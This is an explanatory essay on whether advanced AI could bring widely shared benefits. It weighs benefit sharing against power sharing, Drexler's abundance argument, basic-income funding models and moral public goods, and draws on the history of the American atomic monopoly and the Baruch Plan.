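# Whether a golden age of shared technological benefits is plausible

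## What is meant by a golden age of shared benefits

A golden age of shared benefits is a future in which advanced technology makes nearly everyone much better off, and in which many people hold the wealth, use the technology and have a say in politics. Such hopes are now mostly about artificial intelligence (AI), and some come from the people who build it. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describes a golden age of "scientific discovery and progress". He expects new medicines, materials and sources of clean energy, and perhaps an era in which resources no longer limit human progress. He leaves open which economic arrangements would let everyone thrive.

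In *Our principles*, OpenAI leader Altman (2026) prefers a future in which people at large hold the power of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to one in which a handful of companies control it. About six weeks later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and his colleague Pachocki (2026) set OpenAI the goal of giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human mental abilities). Statements like these come from companies that hope to hold the advantage themselves. They are useful descriptions of a good outcome, but much weaker evidence of what the companies will do once they have something to lose.

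Most writers on the subject focus on AI because it could do human work in general, whereas a loom or a tractor replaced people in one trade. Most people get their share of what an economy produces through wages. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) cites several forecasts in which labour's share of income falls steeply once AI becomes capable and cheap enough, so income would have to be distributed some other way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) raises the worry that people in rich countries would also lose the bargaining power they had from being essential to creating wealth. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, adds that AI spreads easily across borders and matters to national security. He thinks a superabundant and very free world is possible, but his essay focuses on a less likely one in which AI concentrates the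 global economy and breaks democratic institutions.

### Income, use and control

"Sharing AI" can mean different things. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an earlier statement of its aims, OpenAI hoped that the "benefits of, access to, and governance of AGI" would be shared widely and fairly. This wording distinguishes between income and goods, use of the technology, and control over it. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) use four similar categories in *Democratising AI*, because they count taking part in AI development separately from governing it.

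The benefits of AI, its use, and control over it can each be shared without the others. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which a malicious user could use to invent poisons. A few licensed researchers could run the tool while everyone gets the medicines. Shared control can even conflict with shared use, because a public with a real say over AI might vote to restrict access to some systems.

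An invented case shows how people can receive income from a technology without controlling it. On an island of ten thousand people, one company builds a machine that makes food, medicine and electricity for almost nothing. The company pays every islander 4,000 dollars a month, twice the old average wage, and anyone with an account can order from the machine. The islanders are rich and use the technology daily. But the directors set the payment, decide what the machine will make and can close any account, and they may stop paying an islander who campaigns against them. If the company instead paid only 2,500 dollars a month but gave each islander a voting share that it had no right to buy back, the islanders would have less to spend but would be much harder to cut off.

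The first arrangement is benefit sharing, which means giving others income, goods or use of a technology while keeping control of it. The second includes power sharing, which means giving others a say that the giver cannot easily take back, such as votes, ownership with control, or the technology itself. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American AI diplomacy, gives examples of power sharing between states, such as a veto over the development of new systems and a copy of a leading model's weights, the trained numbers that make it run. The essay concedes that the boundary between benefit sharing and power sharing is blurry. A very large, irrevocable payment is formally a benefit, but the recipient can use it to buy a good deal of independence.

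Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, turn the distinction into a ranking of proposals for sharing AI wealth within a country:

- Philanthropy gives the recipients no control at all.
- A universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the state to everyone, leaves citizens with only their votes for the politicians who tax and regulate the machines' owners.
- A sovereign wealth fund, through which the state itself owns shares, adds a shareholder's influence, though officials exercise it on the citizens' behalf.
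- Universal basic capital puts the shares in each citizen's own hands.
- At the far end Trammell and Ho imagine citizens with a switch that could shut down some of the machines, much as strikers withdraw their labour.

They add that a democratic fund voting as one big shareholder might steer companies better than millions of scattered small owners.

The usual reason for caring about control as well as income is the worry that the money will stop coming, because people whose labour is worth little have no means of enforcing the arrangement. Trammell and Ho take this worry seriously but think it may be too fatalistic, since nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour is worth little, above all the elderly. This is fair evidence that habit and law can sustain transfers, but it is a weaker guide to a world without valuable human labour, because today's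 pensioners live among workers who vote, pay the taxes and expect to grow old themselves. Some critics also doubt that benefit sharing between countries is even a step in the right direction. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* argues that, with the United States and China so far ahead, such sharing will most likely reinforce the concentration of power in the world.

### What people are owed and what they will get

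*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) addresses whether holders of a technology ought to share its benefits, which is a separate question from whether they will. It opens with two inventions that saved lives. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps for difficult births and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959 the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt, and after some internal discussion the company let every other carmaker use the design without paying royalties.

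Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's central claim is that advanced technologies belong to the world, meaning that every person, including those who had no direct part in building them, is entitled to some material benefit from them. They offer five arguments. First, people have human rights to essentials that technology can supply. Second, those who can do enormous good with little sacrifice should do it. Third, it is unfair that place of birth decides so much of a person's life. Fourth, inventors draw on a "global tree of knowledge" that countless others grew and still tend. Fifth, the world economy is unjust in ways that give those who profit from it a duty to help correct the injustice.

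The five arguments differ in scope, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. The argument from human rights no longer applies once everyone's basic needs are met. The argument from beneficence depends on how one measures the cost to the developer, which in AI is very large in absolute terms but looks small relative to the possible gain, the measure Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use. Critics in the tradition of the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick would deny that unequal luck, or passive benefit from other people's knowledge, creates an enforceable debt. The claim is modest enough to withstand some of these objections, because it allows inventors a larger return than others and rules out only their keeping the whole benefit. It also covers only material benefit, so the monthly payment in the island example might satisfy it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat a right to a say in how the technology is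 governed as a separate question.

The Chamberlens could have heard all five arguments and still kept their forceps secret, so the arguments don't predict what holders of a great advantage will do. Writers disagree about that. Drexler (2024), in *Paretotopian goal alignment*, argues that with great abundance, holders lose little by sharing and fighting over shares is pointless. Other writers expect a holder to be generous if its control is so secure that it has nothing to fear. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The intelligence curse*, instead expect states and companies to stop investing in people once they no longer need them. The outcome depends largely on how far ahead the holder is, whether it has a rival to worry about, and whether anyone can believe its promises.

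### Advantage, rivalry and promises

A strategic advantage is a lead in technology, wealth or force that lets its holder get its way against others. The owner of the only snowplough in a mountain village has a small one. After a storm she can name her price or choose whose road to clear first, until a neighbour buys a plough too. Writers on AI worry about a *decisive* strategic advantage, a lead so great that nobody can punish the holder for anything it does. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) argues that AI systems might speed up AI research itself, putting one project far ahead of the rest. The labour of that project's machines could then quickly make up more than 99 per cent of the economy, and whoever commanded them would be close to governing the world.

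Relative gains are what one side gains compared with its rival. Suppose closing a street to traffic would raise one café's earnings by 10 per cent and those of the other café on the street by 40. The first café's owner may still object, because he expects his competitor to use the extra money to undercut him. Governments can reason the same way about a technology with military uses and turn down an exchange that would make both countries richer.

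A commitment problem arises when a deal is hard to make because one side could later gain by breaking its promise. Suppose two flatmates are considering a deal in which one pays the rent while the other studies, and then they swap. When the time comes to swap, the graduate will have a good job and no longer need the arrangement. If the first flatmate foresees this, she will not agree, and both will lose a deal that would have suited them.

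Countries might agree that one of them leads in AI while the others hold back, and that the leader shares power and benefits afterwards. Forethought argues that, for the leader, 80 per cent of a very large pie is better than an 80 per cent chance of the whole pie and a 20 per cent chance of nothing. The average amount is the same either way, so the appeal lies in avoiding the risk of getting nothing. But the countries that held back will be at their weakest just when the leader is due to keep its promise. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists ordinary remedies, including a record of kept promises, penalties fixed in advance, and valuables deposited with a neutral party. These work by making the leader lose something if it breaks its promise. A leader with a decisive advantage could accept that loss, and the essay does not solve this problem.

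### How free an act of sharing is

The same transfer can come from kindness or fear, and predicting the next one requires knowing which. The scale below ranks transfers by how freely the holder of the advantage made them, from most to least.

| Kind of sharing | The holder's position | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unforced generosity | It could keep everything without penalty, and gives anyway | Volvo opens its seat-belt patent |
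| Sharing that pays the giver | It expects something back, such as customers, allies or safety | American aid to Western Europe after 1945 |
| Concession under threat | It can refuse, but expects a strike, a revolt or a war if it does | An employer raises wages to end a strike |
| Sharing imposed by others | A state, a court or a stronger power decides for it | A rich citizen pays his taxes |
| Spread that nobody chose | It makes no decision to share; others copy, leak or reinvent | Outsiders obtain Meta's LLaMA model |

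In the last row, somebody always does the copying, but neither the holder nor any authority over the holder chooses to allow it. Meta gave the weights of LLaMA, a language model, only to academics and others whom it approved case by case, but Seger and colleagues recount that the weights leaked within a week and anyone could download them. The Chamberlens lost their exclusive hold on the forceps in a different way, when the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn independently invented a similar device and published it in 1723. Within a decade it was part of standard practice.

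Other cases are harder to classify. A concession becomes more like an imposition as the consequences of refusing get worse, and generosity is harder to separate from self-interest when a gift also improves the giver's reputation, as Volvo's may have done. The answer can also depend on whose freedom is considered, since a government may send aid abroad freely even if the taxpayers who fund it have no choice. In such cases, the best available test is what the holder could have expected to happen if it had kept everything.

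The scale does not rank cases by merit, since a tax may do more good than a gift. It matters for AI because sharing in the middle of the scale depends on other people's power over the holder. Strikers and tax collectors can make a holder share only while it needs or fears them, so a case of forced sharing is poor evidence about a leader whom nobody can force.

### The choice of cases

The cases below range from the American monopoly on the atomic bomb to HIV drugs and OpenAI's cap on its investors' profits. In each, someone held or expected an important advantage and faced an identifiable decision about whether to share it, and the evidence is good enough to draw some conclusions about motives. The cases include gifts, refusals and broken promises.

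A handful of well-known cases cannot establish how often holders of great advantages share them. If seven out of ten ended in sharing, that would not imply a general rate of 70 per cent, because nobody chose the ten at random. Several also involve the United States in the decades after 1945, so they are not independent of one another. The cases can still show which pressures and motives were at work when sharing happened, and what was different when it did not.

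Requiring good evidence introduces its own bias, because people who hide an advantage well leave historians little to find. Three pairs of the Chamberlens' forceps were found only in 1813, when a visitor to the family's old house in Essex noticed a trapdoor in the floor.

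## The argument that abundance makes sharing cheap

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that even selfish actors would have good reason to share if technology made the world rich enough. He presented the argument in a 2018 talk and developed it in his 2024 essay on "Paretotopian" goals. The word combines "utopia" with "Pareto improvement", economists' term for a change that benefits someone and harms nobody. Drexler thinks that if AI could multiply the world's resources a thousandfold, a fair share would be worth so much that fighting for a larger one would be a foolish risk.

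### From fixed resources to a thousandfold gain

Drexler starts with two actors, who might be people, companies or states, dividing a fixed total of 1, say 0.5 each. One can gain only what the other loses, so their interests in resources are directly opposed.

He measures the value of resources by their logarithm. This is one way to represent diminishing returns, where each further unit of wealth usually adds less satisfaction than the last. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling of wealth adds the same value, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

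If the total grows by half, to 1.5, both actors can gain. But if one takes 90 per cent, the other is left with 0.15, less than a third of what it had before, and so has a strong reason to fight. If the total grows to 1,000 instead, even the actor left with 10 per cent has 100, which is 200 times its original holding.

The winner gains little from an unequal split. An equal split gives each actor 500, a thousand times its starting point, which is worth ln(1,000) = 6.91. Taking 90 per cent gives 900, worth ln(1,800) = 7.50. The larger share is therefore worth about 9 per cent more. Drexler writes that "greed brings risk", since trying to take the larger share may provoke a conflict.

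If a failed grab gains nothing and the chance of failure is *p*, the grab is worth (1 − *p*) × 7.50 on average, which falls below 6.91 once *p* exceeds about 8 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for slower growth, and for an actor that values resources linearly, so that twice as much is always twice as good.

| Growth of the total | Value of resources | Gain from an equal split | Gain from taking 90% | Failure risk above which the grab is a bad bet |
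|---|---|---|---|---|
| By half | Logarithmic | 0.41 | 0.99 | 59% |
| Thousandfold | Logarithmic | 6.91 | 7.50 | 8% |
| By half | Linear | 0.25 | 0.85 | 71% |
| Thousandfold | Linear | 499.5 | 899.5 | 44% |

Growth makes both actors more careful, but by very different amounts. The linear actor will still accept a risk of up to 44 per cent, and growth beyond a thousandfold would hardly lower that figure. At the other extreme, an actor that wants no more than a hundred times its original holding would accept no risk, because 500 and 900 are equally good to it. The argument therefore depends at least as much on what the actors want as on how rich the world becomes.

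The argument also depends on when the actors decide. With logarithmic value, the gain from having 90 per cent of the total instead of half is always ln(1.8), or about 0.59, however large the total is. Abundance increases only what an actor stands to lose by grabbing more, and only if the actor decides before the growth has happened. Drexler says in a footnote that decision-makers must face what is in effect a single choice covering the whole expansion. If the thousandfold growth came instead as ten successive doublings, with a new choice at each, only one doubling would be at stake each time. If the actor considers only the current step, the grab would then be worth trying at any failure risk below about 46 per cent. Governments and companies seem more likely to meet AI growth in steps like these than all at once.

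### Wants that never run out

Someone who already has a good house, excellent medicine and all the free time she wants may care little about a second fortune, but very rich actors may want things other than consumption. A ruler who wants as many followers as possible, or a movement that wants to fill other planets with its own way of life, might never reach the point where more resources hardly matter. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives two reasons to take seriously such linear values, under which each additional unit of resources matters as much as the last. First, rich people quickly satisfy the wants that have diminishing returns, so even a weak linear want will come to determine most of their spending. Second, actors with linear values accept riskier bets with higher rewards, so they may eventually own most of the resources.

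Drexler replies that some desires are satiable, and that information goods, such as a design or a film, will matter more. One person can use these without leaving less for others. This is a fair answer about most people's private consumption, but it doesn't address an actor whose goals are linear. The 44 per cent figure still applies to that actor.

The calculation also depends on how likely a grab is to fail. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage might put the risk at 1 per cent, in which case grabbing 90 per cent is worth 7.42 on average, compared with 6.91 from sharing equally. Even if it values resources logarithmically, such a leader has no selfish reason to share, so it would have to care about the others at least a little.

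### A decent minimum and an equal share

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine an economy so large that 5 per cent of it could pay every person on Earth $40,000 a year and provide excellent healthcare and entertainment. They estimate that world output would have to reach 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, which is about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that rate six doublings would take about two centuries. But they cite the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that human-level machine intelligence could shorten the doubling time to a year or even a month.

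Bostrom and colleagues argue that in such a world, the difference between no generosity and a little matters more than the difference between a little and a lot. A poor state that gives away 0.1 per cent of its income changes almost nothing, but an extremely rich state could give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life with the same share. They call the willingness to give at least this much "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

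In the two-actor example, suppose the leader could keep 999.5 of the 1,000 and leave the other actor with its original 0.5. Raising the other to 10, or 1 per cent of the total, would lower the leader's logarithmic value by about 0.01 and raise the other's by 3.0. The leader would do it if it cared about the other even one three-hundredth as much as about itself. Moving from a 90–10 division to an equal one would lower the leader's value by 0.59 and raise the other's by 1.61, so the leader would have to care more than a third as much about the other as about itself. Abundance lets the leader provide a decent minimum at very little sacrifice, but equality still requires a good deal of altruism. Whether people give more as they grow richer is a separate, empirical question.

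Bostrom and colleagues do not try to settle how much equality is right. They ask instead how the arrival of superintelligent AI should shift people's views, whatever those views were beforehand, and they find several reasons for most people to shift towards broad benefit:

- **Compensation for risk.** A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still be exposed to any danger it posed to humanity. If things go well, fairness requires that she receive part of the benefit.
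- **Insurance.** Nobody yet knows who will build the most advanced AI. People with diminishing returns to wealth should want to insure themselves against being among the losers.
- **Fear of upheaval.** AI could concentrate wealth, or reshuffle it so that today's rich become tomorrow's poor. Those who expect to lose have a selfish reason to limit both.
- **Moral uncertainty.** A powerful actor that is unsure of its own moral views can satisfy many rival views at once, if each needs only a tiny fraction of its resources.

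The insurance argument supports promising to share a gain before anyone knows who will get it or how large it will be. Suppose the two actors are equally likely to win almost the whole 1,000, and the loser keeps its original 0.5. Each then has an expected value of 3.80 without a promise to share and 6.91 with a promise to split equally. The promise should also lower the risk of conflict. Bostrom and colleagues worry that developers racing to be first will neglect safety, and a developer that expects a good share even if it comes second has less reason to race. But once an actor thinks its chance of winning is above about 91 per cent, it does better by refusing an equal split, so the promise has to be made early and be binding.

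### Rank and power

Bostrom and colleagues apply epsilon-magnanimity to goals that people object to mainly because of their cost, such as poor relief or animal welfare. The idea is limited because a powerful actor may object to sharing for other reasons. For example, the actor may want a positional good, something people value because they have more of it than others, such as rank or dominance. Even a thousandfold increase in output cannot provide such goods to everyone, just as it cannot give everyone the largest house in the city.

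Drexler argues that people can keep their relative positions while everyone becomes much richer. In the 2018 talk, he imagines billionaires who build starships and remain on top, while the world's poorest people have orbital spacecraft. A rich person who wants to stay ahead of the neighbours could therefore share generously and still be ahead. The argument would not satisfy someone who enjoys wealth only when other people are poor, though such people are presumably rare.

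Power over others is harder to deal with, and Drexler concedes that the value some people place on it "remains problematic". A ruler can hand out spacecraft that cost him almost nothing and still refuse to hold elections because he could lose his position. Bostrom and colleagues think that typical people have diminishing returns to power too, and that most would rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none. That may well be true of most people, but those who reach the top of a government or a large company are not a random sample, and some spent decades competing for power.

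Abundance is therefore a much stronger argument for sharing benefits than for sharing power. In the two-actor example, the leader loses almost nothing by giving away 1 per cent, and the other actor becomes twenty times richer, but the leader still has 99 times as much as the other actor.

### The price of a basic income

An economy 50 times larger than today's is a distant prospect. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, asks what the United States would need to fund a basic income from AI much sooner. His benchmark is a payment of $12,000 a year to every adult, which would cost about 11 per cent of GDP. He calculates how productive AI must become, relative to earlier automation, before the government's share of the resulting income covers the payment.

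Nayebi assumes that machines can do 42 per cent of the tasks in the economy and that no new kinds of work appear. Other tasks still need people, and cheap automation can only partly substitute for them. The government captures 14.5 per cent of the income from automation, roughly the effective rate of American federal corporate tax. Running the AI systems and meeting safety and legal requirements uses up 60 per cent of that income. With his figures for saving, growth and depreciation filled in, his formula reduces to

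required productivity = (7.1 × *b* ÷ *k*)^0.66,

where *b* is the cost of the payment as a share of GDP and *k* is the share of automation income that the government keeps after costs.

AI would therefore have to be about 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation on the tasks it can do, or between 4.8 and 7.6 times under other plausible costs. If the government captured a third of the income instead of 14.5 per cent, the threshold would fall to about 3.2. For a smaller payment, costing 5 per cent of GDP, AI would have to be 3.3 times as productive at today's rate of capture. Nayebi concludes that moderate improvements in taxation or public ownership could do as much as large improvements in AI, and that full nationalisation would add comparatively little.

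The formula produces the headline figure of 5.6 only because it allows automation income to reach 1.9 times GDP, which is impossible. After costs, the government in this model keeps 14.5 per cent of 40 cents, or 5.8 cents, from each dollar of automation income. Even if that income made up all of GDP, the government would keep only 5.8 per cent of GDP, about half of what the payment costs. At one-third capture, the government keeps 13.2 cents and can afford the payment when automation income reaches about 83 per cent of GDP. That is possible, but human work would earn very little in such an economy.

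The correction strengthens Nayebi's main point. On his assumptions, a government that captured less than about 27.5 per cent of the income could never fund the payment from this source, however good AI became. Lower running costs or other taxes would make the payment easier to fund, though it would be harder if companies moved their profits abroad, which the model does not include.

Nayebi also finds that a concentrated AI industry makes the payment easier to fund, because a few dominant companies earn larger profits for the state to tax. He doesn't recommend concentration, since it makes governments and customers dependent on those companies. It could also make the companies strong enough to resist the tax.

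### Goods that everyone values a little

People may agree to give together even when none of them cares enough about others to give alone. Forethought uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to distant poverty. Once it exists, everyone who cares about it has what they wanted, whether or not they paid.

In Forethought's example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each can use it for something that only they value, such as simulations of themselves, or for something that everybody values, such as a flourishing civilisation. Each person values the private use a thousand times as much as the shared use, so people acting alone choose the private use and get 1,000 units of value each. If everyone chooses the shared use, each person gets one unit from every galaxy, or a million units, which is a thousand times better by their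 own standards.

However, each person would prefer to keep his own galaxy while everyone else contributes. By keeping it, he loses one unit of shared value and gains 1,000 units of private value. Forethought considers contracts that take effect only if enough people sign, but finds them fragile. A contract that needs everybody's signature fails if one person refuses, and if only 90 per cent must sign, each person is tempted to leave it to the others. Forethought therefore favours distributing power widely and having a government that can tax people to fund the shared goods they vote for.

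A second example shows why both parts matter. Ten billion people have $100 trillion between them. They get diminishing returns from spending on basic goods, while the value they get from private luxuries and a shared moral good rises linearly with spending. A single ruler who owned everything would spend $400 on basic goods and the rest on private luxuries. If everyone had an equal share but no way to coordinate, they would spend $4 trillion on basic goods and $96 trillion on private luxuries. If they could coordinate, they would spend $1 trillion on basic goods and $99 trillion on the shared good.

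The size of this effect depends on assumptions about what people want, as Forethought acknowledges. Many people today seem to give away a fixed fraction of their income regardless of how much good it does, so coordination would not change how much they give. If people's private wants can be fully satisfied, a single ruler may even fund more of the shared good than a million citizens would, because only one person's wants have to be met first. The shared goal could also be a bad one, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively.

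This argument gives citizens who already share power a strong reason to tax themselves for common purposes, because each gains from the others' contributions. A lone leader who owns everything has no one to trade with, so the argument gives her no reason to hand over power. Forethought mentions one possible exception. If the universe contains very many minds that reason alike, a ruler might treat her own choice as evidence of theirs and fund shared goods in the expectation that they are doing the same. This reasoning is likely to persuade few rulers.

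### A richer rival and the scramble for position

An actor that accepts 100 of the 1,000 units is 200 times richer than before, but it now faces a rival nine times as rich as itself. If wealth can buy weapons, this gap may leave the actor feeling less secure despite its gain. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of his work, Drexler accepts that this is a separate problem: "Radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security."

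He replies that a rival's wealth is dangerous only if the rival can use it to attack. He argues that advanced AI could design and build defensive systems so quickly and on such a scale that attacking would be pointless. States could check one another's forces through what he calls structured transparency, which would reveal particular facts while keeping other secrets hidden. This could work in principle, but nobody has shown that defence would win against attackers who also have advanced AI. The construction period is also a worry, because factories that can produce defensive systems quickly could probably produce offensive ones too.

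*Coercive Cooperation*, a 2025 essay by Drexler, gives illustrative numbers for the choice between two great powers. Each gets 95 if both cooperate. If one dominates, the winner gets 100 and the loser −100. On these numbers, a state would have to be more than 97.5 per cent sure of winning before it did better to seek domination. Drexler admits in a footnote that the small gap between 95 and 100 reflects material welfare alone, and may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or recovering sacred territory. If victory were worth 300 to a state, it would do better to seek domination even with a 50 per cent chance of winning.

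The prospect of abundance could itself start a struggle over who gets it. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that expect AI to take over human work and those with more capital to get more of its labour. They save more now to secure a larger share later. This competition for shares is zero-sum, even though the economy as a whole is growing. States and companies could compete in the same way for chips, energy and military power.

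Drexler does not expect to prevent such a scramble. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he assumes that states will keep competing for now and proposes that analysts prepare plans for cooperation that leaders could adopt once the danger became obvious. In the meantime, he relies on uncertainty to keep states cautious, since none can be sure how fast AI will advance or what its rivals have built in secret. But he notes that if one power became confident of winning, its adversary might see an existential threat and strike first. He offers no way to keep a state from becoming that confident before the plans are ready.

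## The American atomic monopoly

For four years after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, the United States was the only country with atomic weapons. During that time it broke a promise to share its work with Britain, and it offered to hand the technology to an international authority on terms that the Soviet Union rejected. The case is unusual because influential Americans seriously discussed giving up their country's monopoly on a decisive weapon.

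### The promise to Britain

Britain began a bomb programme before the United States did, but moved its scientists into the American project during the war. Under the Quebec Agreement (1943), Roosevelt and Churchill pooled the two countries' work. They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and to use it against anyone else only with each other's consent. Formally, this was power sharing, because Britain had a veto over an American weapon. Britain's commercial rights were much weaker. Since the Americans were paying for most of the plants, Churchill let the president decide what industrial advantages Britain would receive after the war. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both chose to end it.

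Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, describes how cooperation between the two countries ended. In November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation". When Britain asked for help with reactors to make plutonium, a bomb material, Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science. American officials also worried that a new agreement would have to be made public and could harm the coming talks on international control. Negotiations broke down in April 1946. Attlee, the British prime minister, complained that the Americans cooperated readily over uranium ore, which benefited them, but much less readily over know-how, which would benefit Britain.

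Congress then wrote the refusal into law with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it. The act barred the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other nation until Congress declared that effective international safeguards against destructive uses were in place. Anyone who disclosed restricted data in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty. By Arneson's dates, cooperation with Britain had largely stopped about four months before Truman signed the act, although historians often say the act ended it. The wartime promise had been easy to ignore because it was secret, and most American policymakers, including Truman, had not known of it.

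Britain regained limited access to American technical information by trading uranium ore for it. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally, which left Britain with more than it could use while American plants ran short. In January 1948 the United States secured most of the ore and in return agreed to share information in nine technical areas. The new arrangement also replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its veto over the use of the bomb, which it had never had any means of enforcing.

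### What the United States offered the world

Proposals for international control predated the bomb. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union before an arms race began. That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace how such ideas became official policy. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, at first hoped the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with, but he accepted a cooperative approach in late 1945 after finding that it did not.

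In March 1946, a board of consultants that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*). The authority would own the world's uranium and every plant capable of making bomb material, and it would spread those plants among countries so that none had an advantage. A government could still seize the plants on its territory, but everyone would see it happen. The board thought that government would then need about a year to build a bomb, which would give other countries time to respond.

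The consultants expected the American monopoly to end anyway and the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years, but they took care to protect the monopoly in the meantime. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assured readers that the bomb plants would stay on American soil throughout the transition, leaving the United States in "a favorable position" if the plan collapsed. It set no date for ending bomb production.

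Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch toughened it. He added punishments for violators, and he insisted that no country should be able to veto them in the UN Security Council. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech of 14 June to the UN's atomic commission, the American concessions come in this order:

| Stage | What the United States would give | What the Soviet Union had to accept |
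|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Enough information to understand the proposals | Talks on the basis of international control |
| Treaty ratified and Authority created | Further information that the Authority needed for its work | Free access for inspectors, a survey of its uranium and thorium, and no veto over punishment |
| Authority takes over in steps | Control of American atomic activities, on a schedule still to be agreed | International management of all dangerous plants on its territory |
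| Full system working | An end to bomb production, disposal of existing bombs, and full know-how for producing atomic energy | Continued inspection, with punishment for any secret bomb work |

The United States offered to give up all its bombs, but only at the end of the process. It would have kept making them until the control system was fully effective. Baruch also made the whole plan subject to American constitutional processes, which gave the Senate a chance to reject it.

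The arsenal at stake was tiny. In January 1946 the United States had about seven atomic bombs, though its war planners assumed it had 196. Even Truman did not know the size of the arsenal, and he was shocked to learn it in 1947. The United States stood to lose mainly its head start in making more bombs.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each state would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. In December the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council made the vote useless. The talks dragged on until November 1949, two months after the world learned that the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

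### Why the plan failed

One explanation for the failure is the order of the steps. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. The Soviet Union had to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have walked away after the survey and given up very little. The inspectors' findings could also have helped American bombers find their targets.

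Gromyko's order had the opposite fault, because the Americans would have been the weaker side if they had disarmed first. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US House of Representatives, reports Bush's argument that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept large armies. The negotiators tried to settle when the bombs should be destroyed, but could not even agree on what "destruction" meant.

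Inspection was an equally serious obstacle. The United States wanted enough access to find a secret bomb factory, and Stalin's closed government saw that much access as a threat in itself. The Soviet position softened a little. Cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin approved permanent international inspection in November 1946, provided that it came under the Security Council. The Soviet proposals that followed allowed periodic visits to declared plants but, as the commission's majority complained, barely covered hidden ones, where any cheating would most likely have taken place.

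The dispute over the veto, by contrast, was probably a distraction. Wallace and others pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the rest could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. The United States had itself insisted on the veto when the UN was founded, because Congress would not have let foreigners order American troops into battle.

Another explanation is that Stalin would have built a bomb whatever Baruch offered. He had launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before the speech. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". Such a late recollection deserves some caution, but it fits the programme's timing.

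Gromyko's remark also points to doubts about American sincerity. In July 1946 Truman wrote to Baruch that "we should not under any circumstances throw away our gun" until the rest of the world could not arm. That is compatible with the plan, which promised disarmament only after safeguards were working, but it suggests that Truman would have set a very high standard for those safeguards. Zaidi and Dafoe go further and conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda, and they say much the same of the Soviet side. The consultants who wrote the original scheme, though, seem to have believed in it.

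These explanations are compatible, and Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure had more than enough causes. Soviet determination seems the most important, because it would have defeated even a more generous offer. Because the Soviet Union refused, nobody found out whether the United States would have destroyed its last bomb. The plan is therefore good evidence that a leader may offer to share power when it expects to lose its lead anyway, but much weaker evidence that the leader would follow through.

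### Four years without an attack

The United States also did not use its monopoly to destroy the Soviet bomb programme, though prominent people urged it to. Several air force generals favoured a preventive war. George Eliot, a military analyst, proposed in 1949 that the United States bomb Soviet atomic plants if Moscow refused the Baruch Plan. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, known for his pacifism, wanted the United States to threaten war.

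Historians attribute American restraint partly to moral and political factors. The public was tired of war and wanted the troops home, and some policymakers thought an unprovoked attack would violate American principles. Many also believed they could contain the Soviet Union through alliances and economic aid such as the Marshall Plan.

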